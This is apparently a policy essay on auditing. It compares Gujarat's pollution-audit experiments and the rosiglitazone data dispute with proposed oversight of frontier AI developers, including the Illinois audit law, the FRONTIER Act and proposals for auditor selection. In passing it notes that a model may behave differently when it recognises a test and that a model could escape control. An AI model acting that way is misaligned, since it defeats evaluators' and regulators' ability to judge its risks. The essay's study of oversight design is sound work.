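The dirtiest factories had the most to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a factory's utilities in more than 70 percent of cases where its own inspectors found pollution above ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent of cases where pollution was less than one and a half times the limit.

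The team introduced the changes as a package, so we can't tell how much each one contributed. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. Some changes probably work only together, since a fixed fee does little good if the factory can still pick a lenient auditor. The experiment also lasted only two years, and the colleges might eventually have colluded with the auditors.

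The experiment showed that private auditors who lie under one arrangement will mostly tell the truth under another. It did not compare them with public auditors, because the team studied only private auditors' reports. But the private auditors could not have created the better arrangement themselves. The regulator had to order factories to accept them, and its penalties gave the factories a reason to clean up.

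### More visits from state inspectors

The same economists also tested more frequent visits by the state's own inspectors. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment that doubled the inspection rate for a group of factories, with the regulator assigning the extra visits at random. The factories did not choose or pay these inspectors, who could already enter the sites. Compliance rose only slightly, which suggests that a shortage of visits was not the main problem.

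In a 2014 version of the paper, Duflo and colleagues reported that the extra visits more than doubled a factory's chance of being cited for breaking the rules. But the regulator was no more likely to find the extreme polluters, whose emissions were at least five times the limit.

The likely reason is that inspectors already had a fair idea of where to look. When the regulator chose which factories to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year and the ones it expected to be dirtiest up to ten times. The extra random visits therefore went mostly to factories where there was less to find. Using a simulation, Duflo and colleagues estimated that visits chosen by the regulator reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits. This estimate depends on their model's assumptions, but it fits the experiment's results.

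In Gujarat, taking away inspectors' choice of which factories to visit would have weakened enforcement, even though that choice creates a risk of capture by letting inspectors spare their friends. Random assignment wasted what the inspectors knew about the factories. It helped with the auditors because it ended their dependence on the client.

These results don't fit a simple payment-and-access explanation. The inspectors were independent of the factories and had the right to enter them, yet more visits achieved little. The regulator had poor information about how much each factory polluted, and the economists concluded that better monitoring would reduce emissions. Honest private auditors could supply some of that information, so the state needed outsiders more than extra visits here.

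### Judging a drug from summaries

Rosiglitazone, which GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) sold as Avandia, lowers blood sugar in people with type 2 diabetes. The FDA approved it in 1999 on that basis. The first trials were too small to show whether it also affected heart disease, which causes most deaths among diabetics. By 2006 the drug was earning GSK about $3.3 billion a year.

In May 2007, two researchers at the Cleveland Clinic published *Effect of Rosiglitazone on the Risk of Myocardial Infarction and Death* (Nissen and Wolski, 2007), a meta-analysis that pooled the results of 42 trials. They saw no patient records and relied on published papers, documents on the FDA's website and summaries in GSK's online register of trials. They took 35 trials from the register, 26 of which had never appeared in a journal, so they could not have done this study if GSK had disclosed nothing.

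Simply adding up the patients across the trials is misleading, because the trials differed in length and in how ill the patients were, and many had groups of unequal size. The totals were 86 heart attacks among 15,560 patients on rosiglitazone and 72 among 12,283 others, or 0.55 and 0.59 percent, which would make the drug look slightly safer than the alternatives. But one large trial gave rosiglitazone to 1,456 people and other drugs to 2,895, so it would have added more heart attacks to the comparison group even if the drug had no effect.

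Nissen and Wolski therefore compared patients only with others in the same trial. Suppose a trial has 1,000 patients on the drug, 500 on something else and six heart attacks in all. If the drug makes no difference, about four of the six should be among the patients taking it. The researchers subtract this expected number, E, from the observed number, O, and do the same for every trial. The pooled odds ratio, OR, comes from

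ln(OR) = Σ(O − E) / ΣV

where V measures how much the number in each trial would vary by chance.

The odds ratio for heart attacks was 1.43, with a 95 percent interval from 1.03 to 1.98. For deaths from heart and circulatory disease it was 1.64, with an interval from 0.98 to 2.74. A ratio of 1 would mean no effect. The interval for heart attacks only just excludes 1, and the interval for deaths includes it.

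Nissen and Wolski acknowledged that with so few events, reclassifying a handful could change the result. The summaries did not define a heart attack, record when each one happened or show whether the same patient later died. Nissen and Wolski asked GSK to share its data and pointed out that the FDA already held reports the public could not see. Nissen had research funding from several drug companies, including the maker of the rival drug pioglitazone, but required companies to give any consulting fees to charity.

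Other researchers soon challenged the statistics. Friedrich, Beyene and Adhikari (2009), in *Rosiglitazone*, warned that when events are this rare, the result can vary greatly with the method. The review *Thiazolidinediones and Cardiovascular Risk* reports that the increase in heart attacks was no longer statistically significant under some other methods.

Patients who left the trials early created another problem. *Bayesian Random‐Effects Meta‐Analysis of Aggregate Data on Clinical Events* describes a set of 54 rosiglitazone trials that the FDA received in 2010. In 66 percent of them, a larger share of the comparison group than of the rosiglitazone group dropped out. A trial has less time to record a heart attack in someone who leaves early, so a simple count can make the drug look more dangerous than it is.

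### Restriction and reversal

In July 2007 an FDA advisory panel voted 20 to 3 that the evidence pointed to an increased risk, according to the review *Thiazolidinediones*. The FDA added a prominent warning to the label that year. Congress held hearings, and critics asked whether GSK and the FDA should have released similar information earlier. The European regulator suspended the drug in 2010. The FDA kept it on sale but introduced restrictions in 2010 and 2011 that allowed patients to get it only by mail from specialist pharmacies.

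The FDA lifted those restrictions in 2013 because of RECORD, a trial the European regulator had requested in 2000. It followed 4,447 patients for an average of five and a half years. Another review, *Cardiovascular safety of non-insulin pharmacotherapy for type 2 diabetes*, reports that patients on rosiglitazone were hospitalised or died because of cardiovascular disease about as often as the others (ratio 0.99, interval 0.85 to 1.16). For heart attacks alone the ratio was 1.14, but the interval ran from 0.80 to 1.63, so the drug might have prevented a fifth of heart attacks or caused over 60 percent more. *Rosiglitazone use and associated adverse event rates in Canada* reports that the Duke Clinical Research Institute independently re-examined the trial at the FDA's request and confirmed its findings. Other researchers still widely criticised how GSK had designed and run the trial.

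The American and European regulators are both public bodies, and both could ask GSK for data that outsiders lacked. Yet the European regulator suspended rosiglitazone, while the FDA restricted it and later lifted the restrictions. Neither public status nor access easily explains that difference. More likely, the regulators disagreed about how much risk was acceptable when the evidence was uncertain and other diabetes drugs were available.

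### What the patient records added

In 2013 GSK opened an online service where independent researchers could apply for the raw data from its trials. Wallach, Wang and colleagues used it to get the records of 21,156 patients in 33 trials for *Updating insights into rosiglitazone and cardiovascular risk through shared data* (2020). Earlier meta-analyses had used GSK's summaries of 29 of these trials. The records contained more heart attacks than the summaries in 26 of the 29, and fewer deaths from heart and circulatory disease in five.

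The 33 trials contained 280 heart attacks, whereas Nissen and Wolski had found 158 in 42 trials. The two sets of trials overlap only partly, so the difference doesn't directly measure what the summaries left out. The researchers also classified the recorded illnesses themselves, which may explain some of the increase. Even so, the summaries undercounted heart attacks in 26 of 29 trials, which makes them a poor basis for judging a rare harm.

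The additional heart attacks did not make the drug look more dangerous, because the comparison groups had more of them too:

| Data and method | Odds ratio for heart attacks | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of 42 trials (Nissen and Wolski) | 1.43 | 1.03 to 1.98 |
| Patient records, same method | 1.30 | 1.02 to 1.67 |
| Patient records, the method Wallach and colleagues preferred | 1.17 | 0.92 to 1.51 |
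| Patient records plus summaries of other trials | 1.09 | 0.88 to 1.35 |

About half of the fall from 1.43 to 1.17 comes from the change of method. Wallach and colleagues preferred a different method because the 2007 one works badly when a trial's groups are very unequal in size. The estimate fell again when they added trials for which they had only summaries. In a 2020 blog post, *The power of shared data to better understand drug safety*, Wallach, Krumholz and Ross suggest that these smaller and weaker trials obscured a real effect. Another possibility is that doctors enrolled patients with healthier hearts after the alarm in 2007.

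The evidence on heart failure was clearer, with an odds ratio of 1.54 (interval 1.14 to 2.09), but the FDA had been warning about that risk since 2001.

Better access therefore gave a fuller count but didn't settle whether rosiglitazone causes heart attacks. When the researchers compared records and summaries of the same trials, the two gave broadly similar estimates of risk. Most of the trials were designed to measure something else, so information needed to answer the question had never been collected. State data were more decisive with benfluorex, partly because that drug's effect on heart valves was much larger.

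### How far this carries to frontier AI

The evidence that payment matters is stronger than the evidence that access does, because it comes from a randomised experiment that found a large effect. In AI, it applies most directly to paid evaluations such as the one DeepSeek commissioned from Concordia AI. If a common fund paid the fee and someone other than the developer picked the evaluator, the evaluator would have less reason to please the developer. The fund would change little for METR, which refuses company money, and requiring developers to give access to an evaluator they did not choose would matter more.

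Randomly assigning auditors would be harder in AI than in Gujarat, which had hundreds of factories and about 40 audit firms. AI has only a handful of developers and evaluators, so the same pairings would soon recur, and a group that specialises in biology might have to investigate a cyberattack. The Gujarat team suggested longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business. That seems sensible for AI, since METR needed three visits to OpenAI to learn that a word it kept seeing was an agent's name.

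Dishonest reports would also be harder to spot. The suspicious cluster of readings just below the smoke limit was visible only because there were so many factories. When a single developer reports a figure slightly below a threshold, as Anthropic did in August 2026, readers can't tell from the figure alone whether anyone understated it.

The colleges could check the auditors because both measured the same smoke with the same kind of equipment. AI has no comparable agreed measure of danger. A test's result depends on the instructions, tools and time the model gets, and a model may behave differently if it recognises the test. A second team could still rerun a random fifth of an evaluator's tests on a saved copy of the model, which would expose invented or careless results. But if both teams used the same flawed test, they would miss the same hazard, and paying evaluators a bonus for agreement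 would reward that mistake.

The bonus in Gujarat also relied on comparing auditors over many readings of the same pollutants. AI evaluators keep replacing their tests as models outgrow the old ones. By the time a regulator worked out which evaluators were most accurate, they might all be using new tests.

The inspection experiment suggests that AI evaluators should be free to follow their suspicions. There are few enough frontier developers to examine them all, so evaluators mainly have to choose which behaviours to investigate. An evaluator who must spend all its time on a fixed list of tests will probably leave some of its knowledge unused, as happened with the randomly assigned visits. However, Gujarat's inspectors had years of experience with the same factories, whereas AI evaluators meet a new model every few months.

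Anthropic removed most of the best evidence from METR's report on the company, so the report's readers have less to work with than Nissen and Wolski did in 2007, who at least had a count of heart attacks for each trial. But the rosiglitazone dispute suggests that experts might disagree even if they saw everything METR saw. Delay would also matter more for AI. GSK opened its records six years after the dispute began, and they were still useful because the drug had not changed. AI developers replace their models so quickly that records released after six years would come too late for any decision about using the model.

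## Laws and proposals that combine state and outside oversight

By December 2026 Illinois had passed a law requiring large AI developers to hire independent auditors, and members of Congress had proposed similar national rules. Under most of these plans, private auditors examine the developers and public officials act on the findings. The hope is that auditors will catch hazards the state misses and the state will force repairs that auditors can't. Whether this works depends on how much the overseers differ and whether officials listen.

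### How much a second overseer adds

Suppose a technology has 100 hazards. The state detects 40 of them and gets 70 percent of those fixed, so it averts 28. Outsiders detect 80 but get only 25 percent of those fixed, so they avert 20.

Now suppose the outsiders pass everything they find to the state. If their misses are independent of the state's, they miss a fifth of the 60 hazards that the state misses, just as they miss a fifth of hazards overall. That leaves 12 hazards undetected and 88 detected. If the state gets 70 percent of those 88 fixed, it averts about 62. That is well above 28 plus 20, because the state can now use its authority to act on the outsiders' findings.

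| Arrangement | Hazards detected | Hazards averted |
|---|---|---|
| State alone | 40 | 28 |
| Outsiders alone | 80 | 20 |
| Both, with independent misses, and the state acts on all findings | 88 | 62 |
| Both, but the state finds nothing that outsiders miss | 80 | 56 |
| Both, with independent misses, but the state ignores outside findings | 88 | 42 |
| Both, but outsiders find only what the state finds | 40 | 28 |

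When the state ignores outside findings, it still averts 28 hazards on its own. Outside researchers detect 80 percent of the remaining 72 and get a quarter of those fixed, which averts about 14 more. The total of about 42 is about 20 lower than it would be if the state listened to them.

Overlap between what the state and the outsiders miss does less damage in this example, as long as the outsiders still find 80 hazards. But outsiders who use the same company data and tests as the state, and hire from the same small pool of staff, may find little that the state hasn't, or in the worst case nothing. Oversight of frontier AI probably falls between these cases, since METR and the government testing centres have different staff and methods but all depend on what developers show them.

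The figure of 62 also assumes that the state can deal with 88 findings as well as it dealt with 40. If it has only enough staff to get 28 hazards fixed, extra reports will at best help it choose the most serious hazards to fix. Two overseers also raise more false alarms than one. If each independently flags 10 percent of harmless models by mistake, together they will flag 19 percent.

### The Illinois law

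Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026. California and New York already had transparency and reporting rules for large developers, but Illinois was the first state to make them hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law firm Cooley groups parts of the European Union's AI Act with the California and New York laws because all of them generally require developers to assess their own risks and disclose how they manage them (*Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation*, 2026). Disclosure is easy to require, but by itself it leaves the public relying on the developer's account.

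The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. From 1 January 2028, developers of these models must undergo audits if their revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Each developer must publish a framework that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The auditor checks whether the developer has followed its framework and the Act's other transparency rules.

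This leaves a large gap because the developer writes the framework, so a company that promises little and keeps its promises can pass the audit. The law also defines catastrophic risk narrowly. It covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage, and only if the model helps someone make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control. Harm like Mediator's, spread over thousands of separate patients, would not count.

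The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. But the auditor might want the contract again next year, and the Illinois Act does not limit how long a developer can keep the same auditor. Even Gujarat's old pollution audit rules limited this to three years. The Act also does not create a licence for auditors or a body to discipline bad ones. It requires only "demonstrated competence", which includes experience with experts in the safety of frontier models.

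In principle, the auditor has good access. The developer must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what it has published, though it may restrict note-taking and copying. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, as long as it describes what it removed and why. The state also gets a redacted copy. If officials ask to see the report, the developer may still redact it, and the Act has no procedure for challenging a redaction. Illinois could therefore be as poorly informed as the readers of METR's report on Anthropic.

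The state does get some information of its own. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and, normally every three months, send a summary of the risks from models they use internally. The law protects employees who report serious dangers. But Illinois cannot stop a release because an audit went badly. The attorney general can only sue for a penalty of at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. For the smallest company that must hire an auditor, $1 million is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue.

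### The FRONTIER Act

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, which included audits by "independent verification organizations". The draft would also override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. On 23 July the two representatives and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act, which grew out of the draft, according to their announcement, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

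The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) copies much of the Illinois audit for large developers. It adds a stronger check for the very largest developers, which would have to hire a verifier licensed by a new under secretary in the Commerce Department. The table also draws on the sponsors' account of the bill in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

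| | Illinois law | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs a compliance audit | Developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years |
| Who also needs a licensed verifier | Nobody | Developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years |
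| When the duty begins | 1 January 2028 | Audits: one year after the law passes. Verifiers: up to one year after the first suitable licence |
| Highest civil penalty | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for defying an emergency order |
| Power to halt a dangerous model | No | Yes, if the risk of catastrophe is imminent |

The federal thresholds match the danger better than Illinois's do. A start-up that has spent $3 billion on AI but earns $100 million a year would need an audit under the FRONTIER Act but not in Illinois, although its models could be as dangerous as any other company's.

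The verifier, unlike the Illinois auditor, would judge whether a developer's safeguards are good enough. At least every six months, it would send a report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, which would make it harder for the developer to get the findings softened before officials see them. The developer would have 14 days to tell the verifier what it would do about any problems, and the verifier would then have seven days to judge whether that was enough. Officials could read the full report on request, review redactions that seemed too broad and order extra assessments at any time.

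A verifier that found an imminent risk of catastrophe would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend or restrict the model, at first for up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only with a new finding. In the invented example, rules like these would raise the share of outside findings that the state acts on, and that increase produced most of the gain.

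But the developer would still choose its verifier. Each firm applying for a licence would propose its own tests and methods, so developers could look for the most lenient licensed firm. The standard is also loose, since a model passes if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A verifier that expects AI to cure many diseases could accept a lot of danger.

The under secretary would have to revoke a verifier's licence if a model the verifier had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This is a clever rule because a verifier that stays silent about a problem risks losing its licence. But it might encourage verifiers to protect themselves with long lists of minor warnings, and officials would have to work out which ones mattered, as curl's maintainers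 do with AI-written reports.

A licensed verifier would also be almost immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe. People could sue only over death or serious injury, and only with "clear and convincing" evidence of wilful misconduct. Some protection is reasonable, since few firms would take the job if one mistake could bankrupt them. But this much protection would make losing the licence the main penalty for careless work.

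The bill's timing was also weak. Developers would have had to hire a verifier only once the under secretary had licensed one with the capacity to take on the work. Even if the department had written its licensing rules within the required 180 days and issued a licence the same day, developers would have had until about 18 months after the law passed to hire one. If the department had never licensed anyone, the duty would never have begun. Meanwhile, the bill would have barred states from imposing their own audit rules for catastrophic AI risks.

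Congress had not passed the bill by December. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed it as pending in committee in early September, and later that month *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the AI bills that committees approved over the summer had reached the House floor. Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the new version does not override stronger state laws. Obernolte has not formally joined it, though Trahan says they are still talking.

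### Who should choose and pay the auditor?

Supporters of private auditors argue that government cannot hire enough experts or change its rules quickly enough. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose a system of for-profit and non-profit auditors with access to confidential information. They want audits to cover a company's security, decision-making and internal use of models, as well as the models themselves. Their proposal also covers harms such as addiction to AI and encouragement of self-harm, which the Illinois definition leaves out.

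The paper grades audits on four levels by how much an auditor has to take on trust. Brundage and colleagues recommend the lowest level, which matches the best current practice, as the minimum for all frontier AI. The leading developers should soon reach the second level, at which auditors see more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the company as a whole. At the top level, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. Nobody can yet carry out audits at the two highest levels, so even a good audit today could miss what a determined company hides.

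Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of US public companies. The non-profit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. They also call for cooling-off periods when people move between auditors and developers, and for standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor. They leave open who should pay for the audits, but urge people to explore alternatives to payment by the developer. Several of the paper's contributors work for groups that might do such audits, including METR and Apollo Research. These contributors know the work well, but they would also gain from a large market for private auditing.

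*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay from the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), argues that payment is the central flaw in the licensed-verifier model. If developers pay the verifiers, verifiers have to compete for their business, and a strict verifier may lose it to a lenient one. Supporters of the model expect competition to improve standards instead.

The model has spread anyway. Fathom, a non-profit that says it takes no corporate donations, turned it into a template for legislation and supports the FRONTIER Act. Connecticut has created a pilot that lets officials approve up to five verifiers. A certificate from one of them would help a developer in court but not fully protect it. A California bill to shield certified developers from lawsuits failed in 2026, and Virginia has told a state commission to study the idea.

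LawAI would instead require developers to buy liability insurance. An insurer that underestimates a risk may have to pay for the damage, so it has a reason to inspect the developer carefully and charge more for dangerous practices. This is an advantage over a verifier that is nearly immune from lawsuits. A developer could still shop around, but an insurer that offered cheap cover to a reckless company would risk its own money.

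Insurance works less well for the largest disasters, because an insurer can lose only what the policy covers. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $50 billion of damage, and the policy pays at most $1 billion. The expected damage is $50 million a year, but the insurer's expected loss is only $1 million. The insurer has little reason to spend more than that on an inspection, even one that would remove the danger entirely. Insurers also have no record of past AI catastrophes to base prices on. And they pay only when someone can show what caused the harm, which was difficult even for Mediator's patients.

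*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from AI companies and assign an auditor to each audit. This proposal is the closest to the reformed audits in Gujarat.

Its main weakness is that the fee scheme is "opt-in", so a developer with something to hide could stay out. In Gujarat, by contrast, the regulator could order factories to accept the auditors assigned to them. The federation worries that recent Supreme Court decisions have exposed federal agencies to more partisan influence, and it sees private auditors as a partial answer. But the clearinghouse would also be a federal body, so a hostile administration could presumably weaken it by appointing lenient managers or neglecting accreditation.

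| Design | Who picks the auditor | Who pays | Who admits auditors | Who can discipline them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois law | The developer | The developer | Nobody | The law names nobody |
| FRONTIER Act verifiers, July text | The developer, from those with a licence | The developer | Commerce Department | Commerce Department |
| Brundage and colleagues | The developer, with limits on shopping around | Unsettled | An accreditation programme | An "auditor of auditors" |
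| Federation of American Scientists | The clearinghouse | AI companies, through fees | The clearinghouse | The clearinghouse |

### Can the state do its share?

All these designs except the Illinois law need a capable public body, and even Illinois needs officials who can understand an audit report. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology doubts that the federal government is ready. Khan examines a plan OpenAI published in June 2026 that would require the US testing centre to evaluate the most capable models before release. The centre could not block a model, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model before the evaluation was finished. Khan suggests giving a late evaluator a limited extension instead.

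Khan also warns against overriding state laws before a federal system works. Transparency rules could start quickly, because Congress could borrow from California's law and the EU's code of practice. Audits would take much longer, because there is no real pool of qualified auditors and no agreed way to measure loss of control or AI that speeds up its own development. Under OpenAI's plan, the centre would develop the measurements with the companies. That would bring in their expertise, but if developers in effect write the tests, a neutral law and an independent auditor will not help much.

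Khan concludes that the government could do the assessments itself instead of relying on private auditors. Governments usually use private assessors when there are too many products for officials to check, as Stein and colleagues also found, but there are only about five frontier developers. Government assessment might be faster and more independent, though the government would have to recruit examiners from the developers and would struggle to match their salaries.

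Hashim and colleagues describe a new draft bill, the SAFE AI Act, that takes this approach. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used or released them. The commerce secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous, and the testing centre could limit how fast a company's models improve. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would also require government approval before release, but private verifiers would assess the models, as under the revised FRONTIER Act.

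The SAFE AI Act would stop developers from choosing their auditors. But it would depend heavily on a centre that lost two directors in 2026, and on a commerce secretary whom the president can dismiss at will. If the government suppressed a finding, there might be no private verifier with the same access to contradict it. Hashim and colleagues consider the act the strongest of the three bills, but object that most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

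On 3 December the White House and six AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX) agreed on a deadline of 31 December 2026 for the companies to hire external safety auditors, as Stan reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). The underlying accord is not binding, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The companies had four weeks to find auditors in a field with very few of them, and no federal law yet defined who was qualified to do the work.
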